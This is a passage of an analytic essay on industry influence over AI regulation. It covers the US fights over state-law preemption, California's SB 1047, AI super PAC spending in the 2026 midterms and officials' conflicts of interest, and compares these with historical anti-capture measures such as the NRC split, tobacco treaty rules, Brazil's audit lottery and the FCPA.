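On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws. The outcome was less certain than the margin suggests. The ban's supporters had been close to a majority until the day before, when a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was worried about its effect on children and musicians, collapsed. Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor in the Senate, then voted to remove it too. The industry had powerful allies, but Republican governors and most state attorneys general had also opposed the ban.

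In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The order could not repeal those laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, contends that no president or agency can do so, and has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

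In June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a more serious bargain. Their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also objected (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law (Addicting Info, *Who gets to regulate AI?*).

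DuPont accepted a treaty on CFCs partly because it expected strict American rules otherwise. State laws put similar pressure on AI companies, which have more reason to accept federal audits if the alternative is a growing collection of state rules. The proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws would have removed this pressure without getting anything in return, whereas the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have used it to get concessions from the companies.

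### Two opposite accusations

Each side in these fights accuses the other of capture. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a version of this charge in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. It describes a "swift and aggressive narrative attack" on AI regulation, followed by a complete reversal of US federal policy and growing reluctance to regulate in Europe.

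The companies' own record makes this accusation more convincing. In 2023 their leaders said that AI might endanger humanity and asked to be regulated. When legislators proposed bills, most of the companies opposed each one, objecting that it came from a state, came too early or covered the wrong thing. Altman proposed licences in 2023, but in May 2025 he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". The companies also employ many of the experts officials would need to judge these objections.

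Yew and Judge argue that even safety research can help companies avoid binding rules. Companies present their safety tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises but say that the science is too young for legislation. They quote Amodei's view that its immaturity is "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then becomes the priority, and the voluntary arrangements continue in the meantime. Kehoe's demand for proof had a similar effect in the lead industry. But Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless, and a company may honestly believe that its tests are the best available but still not good enough to write into law. One way to distinguish honest doubt from stalling is to ask what evidence would change the company's mind. DuPont answered that question publicly, but Ethyl never did.

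The opposite accusation is that the leading laboratories want strict rules because they can afford to comply and their rivals can't. The investor Marc Andreessen made this accusation in a 2023 essay that borrowed Yandle's distinction between bootleggers and Baptists. His Baptists sincerely fear a catastrophe, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

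This suspicion is reasonable, given the protection that airlines and truckers once had. A licensing agency would depend on the leading laboratories for expertise. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says in *The political economy of artificial intelligence* that established AI companies often write the rules that govern them. Developers of open-source models, which compete with the laboratories' paid products, would find it hardest to satisfy a regulator, because they can't control what other people do with the copies. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf makes an academic version of the argument in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), whose abstract Longterm Wiki reproduces. He warns that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, in which powerful organisations use regulations to enrich themselves unjustly.

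Andreessen's argument is stronger against Altman's 2023 licensing proposal than against the laws that states passed. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, that is 5% of a $100 million training budget and 0.5% of a $1 billion one. The company with the smaller budget is at a disadvantage, but hardly a fatal one, and most start-ups would fall below the thresholds in SB 1047 and SB 53 anyway. A licence that took nine months to obtain would be much worse for a newcomer.

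The accusation also fits the lobbying record poorly. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which a laboratory trying to shut out rivals should have welcomed. The accusation fits Anthropic better, because it endorsed SB 53, which made other large companies publish the kind of safety plan Anthropic already had. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that big companies sometimes support rules for this reason. But we would expect the same from a company that believed its own warnings, so the endorsement doesn't show what Anthropic's motives were. The accusers also have a stake in the outcome. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Wei and colleagues cite him among those whose talk of regulatory capture seems to serve their own interests.

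### What the studies found

Wei and colleagues interviewed experts about industry influence on AI policy in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. In 15 of them, experts named agenda-setting (influence over which problems and remedies officials discuss). Thirteen named direct advocacy, ten named influence over academics, and only four thought that donations and gifts were already important. Most feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of these said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars.

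Most of the experts did not think that the industry had already captured American policy. None of them worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so the group probably leaned towards suspicion of the industry, which makes their view stronger evidence. But the interviews took place before the fights over SB 1047 and preemption, and some of the experts might answer differently now.

Birhane and colleagues sorted companies' methods of capture into 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, private meetings and "playing victim", then searched 100 news articles for them and found 249 instances. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters stories from around the time of the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from the researchers' own collection.

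That number counts reports of behaviour that might lead to capture. It does not measure how often companies changed a policy, because failed lobbying counts as much as successful lobbying. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Many of the instances involve alleged breaches of copyright, privacy or competition law, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, says they "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

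The choice of articles also affects the results a great deal. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. Labelling the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion. For example, one reader had classed Mistral's partnership with a German defence company as economic coercion of the government, and the team dropped the label. The study is useful as a catalogue of methods, but its total is weak evidence of how much influence companies have.

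American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule, and a company could try to overwhelm an agency with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., November 2026) tested for this in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information related to AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from companies. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many as companies did and relied more on laws and government documents, so companies may leave some of the sourcing to them.

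This is evidence against the idea that companies get their way by giving regulators large amounts of research, at least through public comments. It is weaker evidence about their overall influence, because Tran and colleagues counted citations and did not check whether agencies followed the advice. A company with data nobody else can see may persuade an official without citing anything, including in a private meeting.

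### SB 1047 and the four questions

SB 1047 is a good case for applying the four questions because one person made the final decision, gave his reasons, and decided on a similar bill a year later.

The bill would probably have reduced risk, and it had passed both houses and needed only a signature. Nobody could show how much it would have reduced the risk, and critics reasonably argued that a small model trained on biological data might be more dangerous than a large chatbot. But the bill's audits and duty of care would have given the largest developers more reason to look for dangers before releasing a model.

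Private interests openly campaigned against it. California's disclosures list the bills a company lobbied on but not the amount it spent on each, so the cost of the campaign is unknown.

Wiener rewrote parts of the bill to meet Anthropic's objections. It is less clear whether companies caused the veto. Newsom wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might well be warranted. He did not adopt OpenAI's argument that the matter belonged to Congress. He mainly objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and so could give the public a false sense of security.

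That explanation is less convincing because Newsom later signed SB 53, which also applies only to very large models and places its main duties only on very large companies. The main differences from the vetoed bill were that SB 53 required much less of the companies and that they fought it less. This suggests that the burden on the industry mattered more to him than the veto message implied. There is also an innocent explanation. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 roughly matches their June 2025 report, which recommended transparency and protection for whistleblowers.

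The bill might have failed even without the companies' opposition. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed it, and so did academics who feared for open-source research. Some of these opponents had ties to the industry, but many did not. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a widespread belief among policymakers that safeguards would make their country lose the race for AI dominance. Companies encourage that belief, but officials who worry about China can come to it on their own.

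Voters do not seem to have been the obstacle. In a national survey reported in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 73% favoured compulsory safety measures and government approval before release, while 7% preferred no regulation. The majority's choice was stricter than anything in SB 1047. The AI Policy Institute, which ran the poll, campaigns for regulation, and respondents who favour regulation may not care enough about it to change their vote. Still, Newsom had little to fear from the public if he signed the bill.

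He vetoed only about one in six of the bills that reached him that year, so a bill with large majorities and public support would normally have become law. Industry opposition is the most likely reason this one did not, though the evidence falls well short of proof. The veto delayed compulsory safety plans from January 2025 to January 2026, which probably made little difference because most of the leading developers had already promised to publish such plans. Losing the audits and the duty of care was more serious, because California has not replaced either.

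## Campaign money and officials' private interests in US AI policy, 2025–2026

Five weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a long-standing critic of cryptocurrency, lost his seat. The cryptocurrency industry spent $40.1 million on his race, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), mainly through a super PAC called Fairshake. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections, but may not give money to candidates or coordinate spending with them. The following summer, AI investors and executives set up a fund on the same model.

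### How a few attacks can influence hundreds of legislators

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a campaign spending strategy of building a huge reserve, using it to punish candidates who favour rules the donors oppose, and giving smaller sums to allies in both parties.

Suppose it costs $8 million to attack one member of Congress. Attacking all 535 would cost $4.3 billion, which no industry would pay, but a fund with $100 million could attack twelve. If it chose its targets at random, each member would face about a 2% chance of attack, and most would ignore the threat. If the fund instead promises to attack whoever leads the next bill, the leader can expect an attack and everyone else is safe, so each member has a reason to let somebody else go first. The threat therefore deters members from starting legislation more than from voting for it. It depends on occasional attacks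 that other politicians believe were decisive.

In 2025 Congress passed a law that the cryptocurrency industry wanted on stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The industry's money seems to have helped, but President Trump also supported the law, and White House support tends to matter more.

### The two networks

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and Public First a few months later. Each has one arm that supports Democrats and one that supports Republicans.

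| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation under one national law | Stronger safeguards, with room for state laws |
| Best-known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic (with limits on use), Dario Amodei |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz, who run the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife together gave another $25 million. The Campaign Legal Center, which monitors campaign finance, lists a further $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, which would bring the total to $125 million. The further $50 million is probably the partners' donations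 counted twice, because election filings can list a firm's donation under its owners' names too. A total of $125 million would also exceed the $107 million that all AI-focused PACs together had raised by August 2026, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Austin Jenkins, 2026).

Public First's parent organisation, Public First Action, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June. It doesn't publish a list of donors, but Anthropic has disclosed giving it $20 million on condition that it spend the money on public education about AI policy and not on elections (CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026)). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the network $1 million himself. The condition on Anthropic's gift may matter less than it appears to, because if Public First Action already planned to spend $20 million on education,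 the gift would free that amount for elections. If it would otherwise have spent nothing on education, the condition would keep all of Anthropic's money out of campaigns.

The networks' leaders disagree less than their advertising suggests. Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future told CNBC that his group supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, said he could accept a national law that overrides state laws if it dealt with the problems comprehensively. Each network also has backers who could profit from the policies it supports.

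### The fight over Alex Bores

In November 2025 Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Bores was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. According to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, he was not close to leading at the time, and the attention helped his campaign.

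Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Total outside spending passed $40 million, the most for any House primary in 2026. On 23 June, Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39% of the vote.

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised much the same AI policy as Bores. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you". *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that observers had expected Lasher to beat Bores and that he had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. Leading the Future's money may therefore not have changed who won, and Lasher would vote on AI much as Bores would have.

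The attack's effectiveness as a warning is less clear. Bores lost, but he rose from obscurity to second place. An article republished by the advocacy group Encode AI cites an anonymous person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy, who said the network was unlikely to run another such campaign against a candidate. If other politicians believe that, they have less to fear from leading the next bill.

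### Where the $79 million went

AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, by White's count. Of this, $50.2 million was meant to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans, though money spent in primaries often helps one member of a party against another. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports less, with $50.7 million spent on primaries and $8.5 million on the general election. Published figures for individual candidates also differ, mostly because reporters counted different groups.

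| Spending | Lower figure | Higher figure | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI super PACs | $59.2 million (The Intercept) | $79 million (White) | The lower figure covers only the two main networks and stops in late October |
| For and against Bores | $21.3 million (Sledge) | $27 million (Rogelberg) | The higher figure includes other groups that favour regulation |
| For Darline Graham | $4.1 million (White's election results) | $4.8 million (Sataua) | The higher figure includes a super PAC that promotes data centres |

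The industry spent more to support Graham, a Republican, than it spent on any other candidate in a competitive general election. She ran for the Senate in South Carolina and lost, 46.7% to 51.1%, to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White found that 72% went to competitive races, but that figure includes primaries and combines AI and cryptocurrency money. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left afterwards.

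Spending in safe seats makes a network look powerful. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, and one had lost. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% for 2026. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

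### Payments through two new companies

The public can see who gave money to Leading the Future but not who ultimately received most of it. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that the network's two arms were paying nearly all their bills through two companies. Think Big had sent 96.8% of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission about 94% to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and had no website. By October 2026 the network had sent more than $30 million through them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's reporting.

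US law requires a super PAC to disclose whom it pays, but under a 1983 FEC opinion it need not disclose whom its vendors pay, as long as those vendors are truly independent. The Campaign Legal Center argues that these two companies are not, because they seem to have no customers outside the network. Leading the Future says its methods are legal, and the law is somewhat unsettled. In 2022, three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 campaign committee. The FEC now has too few members to rule on the current complaint.

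Public First Action and Build American AI, a non-profit linked to Leading the Future, do not have to name their donors, so voters may not learn who funds them.

### Did the money fail?

The simplest explanation for the results is that voters disliked the industry and punished its candidates. Rouhandeh (2026), *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75% of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. In another poll, of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to vote for a candidate. However, a super PAC that wants stricter AI rules commissioned that poll, and people asked directly about a special interest usually say they disapprove. Blue Rose Research also found that AI ranked only 29th in importance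 to voters among 39 issues.

Graham's defeat is weaker evidence of a backlash than it seems, because 2026 was a bad year for Republicans. AI groups spent only $81,000 supporting the Republican senator in Kansas, and he lost too, as did Republican candidates for the Senate in Iowa, Maine and Texas (White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). The Republicans Public First backed did not do much better than those Leading the Future backed. Public First spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in Alabama and $857,000 on Scott Singer in Florida, and both lost. Voters who wanted stricter AI rules had no obvious reason to reject Public First's candidates, so party loyalty probably explains more of these defeats than AI does.

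Alternatively, the money may have worked by frightening legislators who were never targets. Election results can't test this, because the evidence would be a bill that nobody introduced, as with the missing air pollution law in Gary. It is also unclear why Leading the Future held money back. Its leaders may have feared a backlash or wanted a reserve for future threats.

There are some signs that deterrence failed. Sledge told The Intercept's podcast that general-election candidates were competing to appear more supportive of AI regulation. Carson has seen more AI bills and more discussion of them, though he has reason to want this to be true. But Sledge also suggested that the networks back safe candidates to get "a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a law. An industry that mainly wants to prevent legislation may not need to win many close elections.

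The two networks' spending may also have cancelled out. This may be partly true of New York, although the side that spent nearly twice as much still lost. It can't explain much elsewhere, because the networks rarely opposed each other in the same race. One exception was Florida's 25th district, where Think Big spent about $260,000 for the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer. Public First's money could have had a larger effect on the threat of attack spending, because a legislator who expects $15 million in support has much less to fear from an $8 million attack.

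### What the new Congress could reveal

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and the first months should provide better evidence than the elections did of how campaign money affects members' work on AI policy. If the threat of campaign spending deters members, those who face close elections should be less willing to lead strict AI bills than they were before August 2025, while those who are retiring or have very safe seats should have changed less. If instead the networks' support gains them favors, the members they supported should do more for them than their earlier records would predict, perhaps by changing a few words of a bill in committee.

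Comparing votes alone would exaggerate the money's effect, because both networks, like most donors, supported people who already agreed with them. Newsweek's September 2026 ratings of every member's position on AI give researchers a rough baseline, though the networks had been spending for months by then. A bill's failure would also be weak evidence of the money's effect, since President Trump can veto it whatever the industry does.

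The AI industry spends money on state as well as federal elections, and states have passed most of the AI laws so far. Austin Jenkins reports that AI companies had put more than $20 million into state races by August, most of it from Meta and Google.

### David Sacks's investments

An official who owns shares in the companies his decisions affect has a reason to favour them even if they never give him anything. Federal law makes it a crime for most executive branch officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances. The government can waive the ban if it judges an official's interest too small to be likely to affect his work. The ban doesn't apply to the president or vice-president.

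In 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency while still working at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. The White House gave him a conflict-of-interest waiver for each subject. Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related investments, and he had sold or begun to sell stakes in several large AI companies. That November, the *New York Times* reported that he had kept 708 technology investments, including at least 449 in AI-related companies that his policies could help.

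Sacks rejected the article's account, and his lawyers accused the newspaper of setting out to find a conflict of interest that didn't exist. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules for government employees and that the job had cost him money. The White House also defended him.

Sacks's investments and waivers are established, as is his support for policies that much of the AI industry wanted, including looser limits on chip exports and preemption of state laws. Nobody has shown that he supported these policies to make money, and many technology investors with no government job hold the same views. The count of 449 companies is also a poor measure of how much he stood to gain, since nearly every software company now advertises some use of AI, and a stake in one of them could be worth very little. But the public filings did not include the value of the investments he kept, so outsiders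 can't check whether it was small enough to justify a waiver.

### The Emirati chips and the Trump family's company

The most serious allegations concern the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips, partly to keep them from reaching China. Biden administration officials had worried about G42, an Emirati AI company with past ties to Chinese firms. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

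In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an investment company backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm, for $500 million. Eric Trump signed the agreement four days before his father's inauguration in January 2025. The buyer paid half the money up front, and $187 million of it went to Trump family companies. At least $31 million went to companies connected to the family of Steve Witkoff, whom Trump had chosen as his Middle East envoy.

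On 1 May 2025, Witkoff's son Zach announced that MGX, another investment company chaired by Tahnoon, would use a stablecoin issued by the families' firm, World Liberty, to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The issuer of a stablecoin can invest the dollars it receives and keep the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in use. Two weeks later, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and the UAE announced a plan that could give the UAE access to hundreds of thousands of advanced American chips a year, some of them for G42.

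World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff had any part in selling the stake and that the sale gave the buyer no influence over policy. Trump said he didn't know about the investment and that his sons handled the business. The White House said his assets were in a trust managed by his children and that he had no conflict of interest. The *New York Times* examined the stablecoin and chip deals in September 2025 and found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other.

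The payments and the chip agreement are well documented, but an exchange of one for the other, which a bribery case would have to prove, is not. Even so, the president's family had received a great deal of money from a foreign official whose companies needed his administration's permission to buy chips. That is a conflict of interest whether or not the money changed the decision.

There were other reasons to approve the exports. Supporters argued that if the United States refused, the UAE would turn to Chinese suppliers. The Emiratis also promised large investments in American data centres. American chipmakers and cloud companies had lobbied against the Biden administration's export limits, and Sacks opposed those limits too. Biden's officials had allowed Microsoft to send some advanced chips to the UAE. A different president might well have approved a smaller deal with stricter conditions,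 but the public evidence can't show how much smaller.

It is also debatable whether refusing the chips would have made the world safer. Strict limits would have made it harder for China to get the chips through the UAE and kept more of the world's computing power in countries whose courts and legislatures can examine how companies use it. But they might have helped Chinese chipmakers find new customers and left the US government with less influence over Emirati AI.

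Internal records could answer some of these questions, such as who in the White House knew about the 49% stake and whether security officials wanted stricter conditions. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the companies and officials involved, though the White House can challenge the subpoenas in court.

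## Rules against capture and what they have achieved, 1974–2026

Most rules against capture try to prevent conflicts of interest, whereas subpoenas can expose them only after an official has acted. One of the simplest preventive measures is to split up an agency that has a dual mandate.

### Splitting an agency

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress voted to abolish it in October 1974, and the change took effect about three months later. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the safety work, while research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

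Old habits persisted because the new regulator, the NRC, inherited much of its staff. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old habit of promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC. Late in 2001, NRC engineers suspected cracks at Davis-Besse, one of the two Ohio plants that FirstEnergy later paid Larry Householder to rescue. They drafted an order to shut the reactor for inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling, and the NRC let the reactor run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the company money. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about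 its earlier inspections.

The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict of interest. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and inspected their rigs. In 2008 investigators reported that some of its staff had taken gifts from oil companies and used drugs with the companies' employees. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and started the largest offshore oil spill in American history. By October 2011 the department had divided the service into three. But in 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that the new safety bureau was still using investigation procedures from before the spill.

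No comparable spill has happened in American waters since the split, but this is weak evidence that the split worked. If such spills happened once every 40 years on average, there would be a 68% chance of going 15 years without one even if the reform had achieved nothing.

### Is the nuclear regulator too strict?

Critics of the NRC argue that an agency with no duty to promote nuclear power became too cautious and held back low-carbon electricity. President Trump's Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, takes this view. By its count, 133 of the reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation.

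Too much caution can kill people. A widely used estimate puts the deaths from coal power at about 25 per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution, and a large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year. Delaying one reactor by a year could therefore cause about 200 deaths if coal plants fill the gap, or closer to 20 if gas plants do.

It is less clear that the NRC caused the shortage of new reactors. Utilities cancelled dozens of orders in the 1970s and 1980s because demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing became expensive. Later, gas became cheap. The two recent reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, largely because of construction problems. Strict rules probably made these problems worse, but I doubt that a more relaxed regulator would have produced a building boom.

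The government is now pushing the NRC the other way. The order requires it to decide on a new reactor within 18 months and, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets companies support their applications with test data from demonstration reactors built under Energy Department or Pentagon programmes. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor* (2026) reports that applicants must still meet the NRC's safety requirements and explain how their reactor differs from the demonstration. But the Energy Department inherited the old commission's promotional work, so some of the safety evidence will again come from an agency that promotes nuclear power.

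In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its independent committee of safety experts to new designs and other significant safety issues. The committee's chairman supported the change, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The change may well save time on familiar designs, but it is risky because someone has to decide in advance which issues are significant, and the regulator had misjudged that at Fukushima.

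### Keeping the industry out of the room

Because tobacco companies had spent decades presenting themselves as partners in health research, governments included a clause about the industry in the World Health Organization treaty on tobacco they agreed in 2003. The clause, Article 5.3, requires members to protect their health policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines adopted in 2008 tell officials to meet tobacco companies only when necessary to regulate them, to make those meetings public, and to refuse gifts, partnerships and draft laws from the companies.

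Compliance with Article 5.3 is patchy. The Philippines restricted officials' contact with the tobacco industry in 2010, but an older law gave the industry a seat on the committee that oversees tobacco rules. China's biggest tobacco company is a state monopoly, and officials from the agency that runs it have joined the country's delegations to treaty meetings. In a campaigners' 2023 index of 90 countries, industry interference had worsened in 43 and eased in 29. Article 5.3 does at least give health ministers an official reason to refuse meetings with the industry. Smoking has fallen in most of the world since 2003, but governments also raised taxes and banned advertising, so how much Article 5.3 contributed is unknown.

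Several developing countries have asked for conflict-of-interest rules at the UN climate talks since 2016, but the United States and other rich countries resisted. In 2023 the organisers began requiring participants to state whom they work for. Campaigners counted 2,456 fossil-fuel lobbyists at that year's conference in Dubai, whose president also ran the Emirati state oil company. By the 2025 conference, governments had still not adopted anything like Article 5.3. Such a rule might not achieve much, because many of the lobbyists attend as members of national delegations, and a government that depends on oil revenue will defend oil even without lobbyists present.

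Birhane and colleagues cite the tobacco example in calling for binding rules on contacts between AI companies and governments. But an AI regulator needs to know what unreleased models can do, and usually only their developers can tell it, whereas a health ministry can write a cigarette tax without information from cigarette companies. A narrower rule might work better. It would let companies supply data and criticise drafts in public, but require officials to write the reasons for a decision themselves. Japan's old nuclear regulators went wrong when they asked TEPCO to write the justification for a weak rule. The narrower rule would have prohibited that while still letting them ask for TEPCO's data.

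### Brazil's lottery for auditors

The best evidence on any anti-corruption measure comes from Brazil. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. Ten to fifteen auditors spent a week or two in each town, examining accounts and checking whether the schools and clinics paid for with those funds existed. By February 2015 the government had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

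*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared towns facing their first audit with towns already audited. Because the lottery chose towns at random, the two groups should have been alike apart from the earlier audit. Auditors found 8% less corruption in the towns they had audited before, and an earlier audit made later legal action 20% more likely. Each additional audit of a neighbouring town also lowered corruption by 7.5% where there were local media to report the news.

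Avis and colleagues used a model to estimate that 72% of the reduction came from mayors' fear of prosecution and other consequences unrelated to elections. Fear of losing votes mattered much less. This suggests that audits would do little without the threat of prosecution.

In a sample of reports, towns had diverted 30% of the money the auditors checked, and an 8% reduction would still leave more than 27%. The audits also did not reduce ordinary mismanagement, which matters for safety because a regulator can neglect a hazard without stealing anything. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, found little improvement among the permanent officials who work under the mayors. Management improved for four years, but only in highly corrupt towns.

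Audits seem to work better when officials know they are coming. In an Indonesian experiment that Avis and colleagues describe, about 24% of the money for village building projects went missing, and the certainty of an audit cut this by eight percentage points, or a third. Brazil could not guarantee an audit in each of its more than 5,000 municipalities, but a government could easily inspect every company that builds the most capable AI models.

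### Laws against bribing foreign officials

After the Watergate scandal, more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977, which made it a crime to bribe foreign officials. American exporters complained that their foreign rivals could still pay bribes, but no international convention bound the other rich countries until 1999. Britain's Bribery Act of 2010 went further by making a company guilty if anyone working for it pays a bribe, unless it can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The British prosecutions of Innospec had to rely on older law.

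Enforcement depends heavily on a few countries. According to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026), members of its Anti-Bribery Convention had punished at least 752 people and 315 companies in criminal proceedings by the end of 2024, but 16 of the 46 members had never punished anyone. These figures cover only punishments, so they can't show whether bribery has become rarer.

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause enforcement of the FCPA and review its policy. Parker, Holtmeier and colleagues (2026), in *FCPA Year-in-Review*, counted seven Justice Department cases that year and none from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the lowest total since their law firm began counting in 2010. Just Security's *A Year Later* reports that prosecutors dropped about half of their active investigations. The pause ended in June 2025, and some cases have continued.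 Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that a former aircraft-maintenance sales manager pleaded guilty that month, but his employer had settled its part of the case in 2012.

Under the new guidelines, prosecutors are to concentrate on bribery that involves cartels, harms identifiable American companies, threatens national security or shows clear corrupt intent by individuals. Setting priorities is sensible, but none of these covers harm to the public in the country where the bribe is paid. Innospec's attempt to sabotage the Iraqi fuel trial would qualify easily, because the rival additive came from an American company. The Indonesian bribes, which probably harmed far more people, would qualify only on the evidence of intent. Companies also have to consider the next administration, since prosecutors generally have five years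 to bring a case.

The FCPA punishes only those who pay bribes, but a law of December 2023 lets American prosecutors charge the foreign officials who take them. Prosecutors announced the first case under it in November 2026, against a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta. She allegedly sold appointments at the consulate for less than $300 each, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026). If the law had existed in 2002, it could in principle have covered the Indonesian officials who took Innospec's money, though prosecutors would still have needed to get them into an American court.

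### What American courts count as corruption

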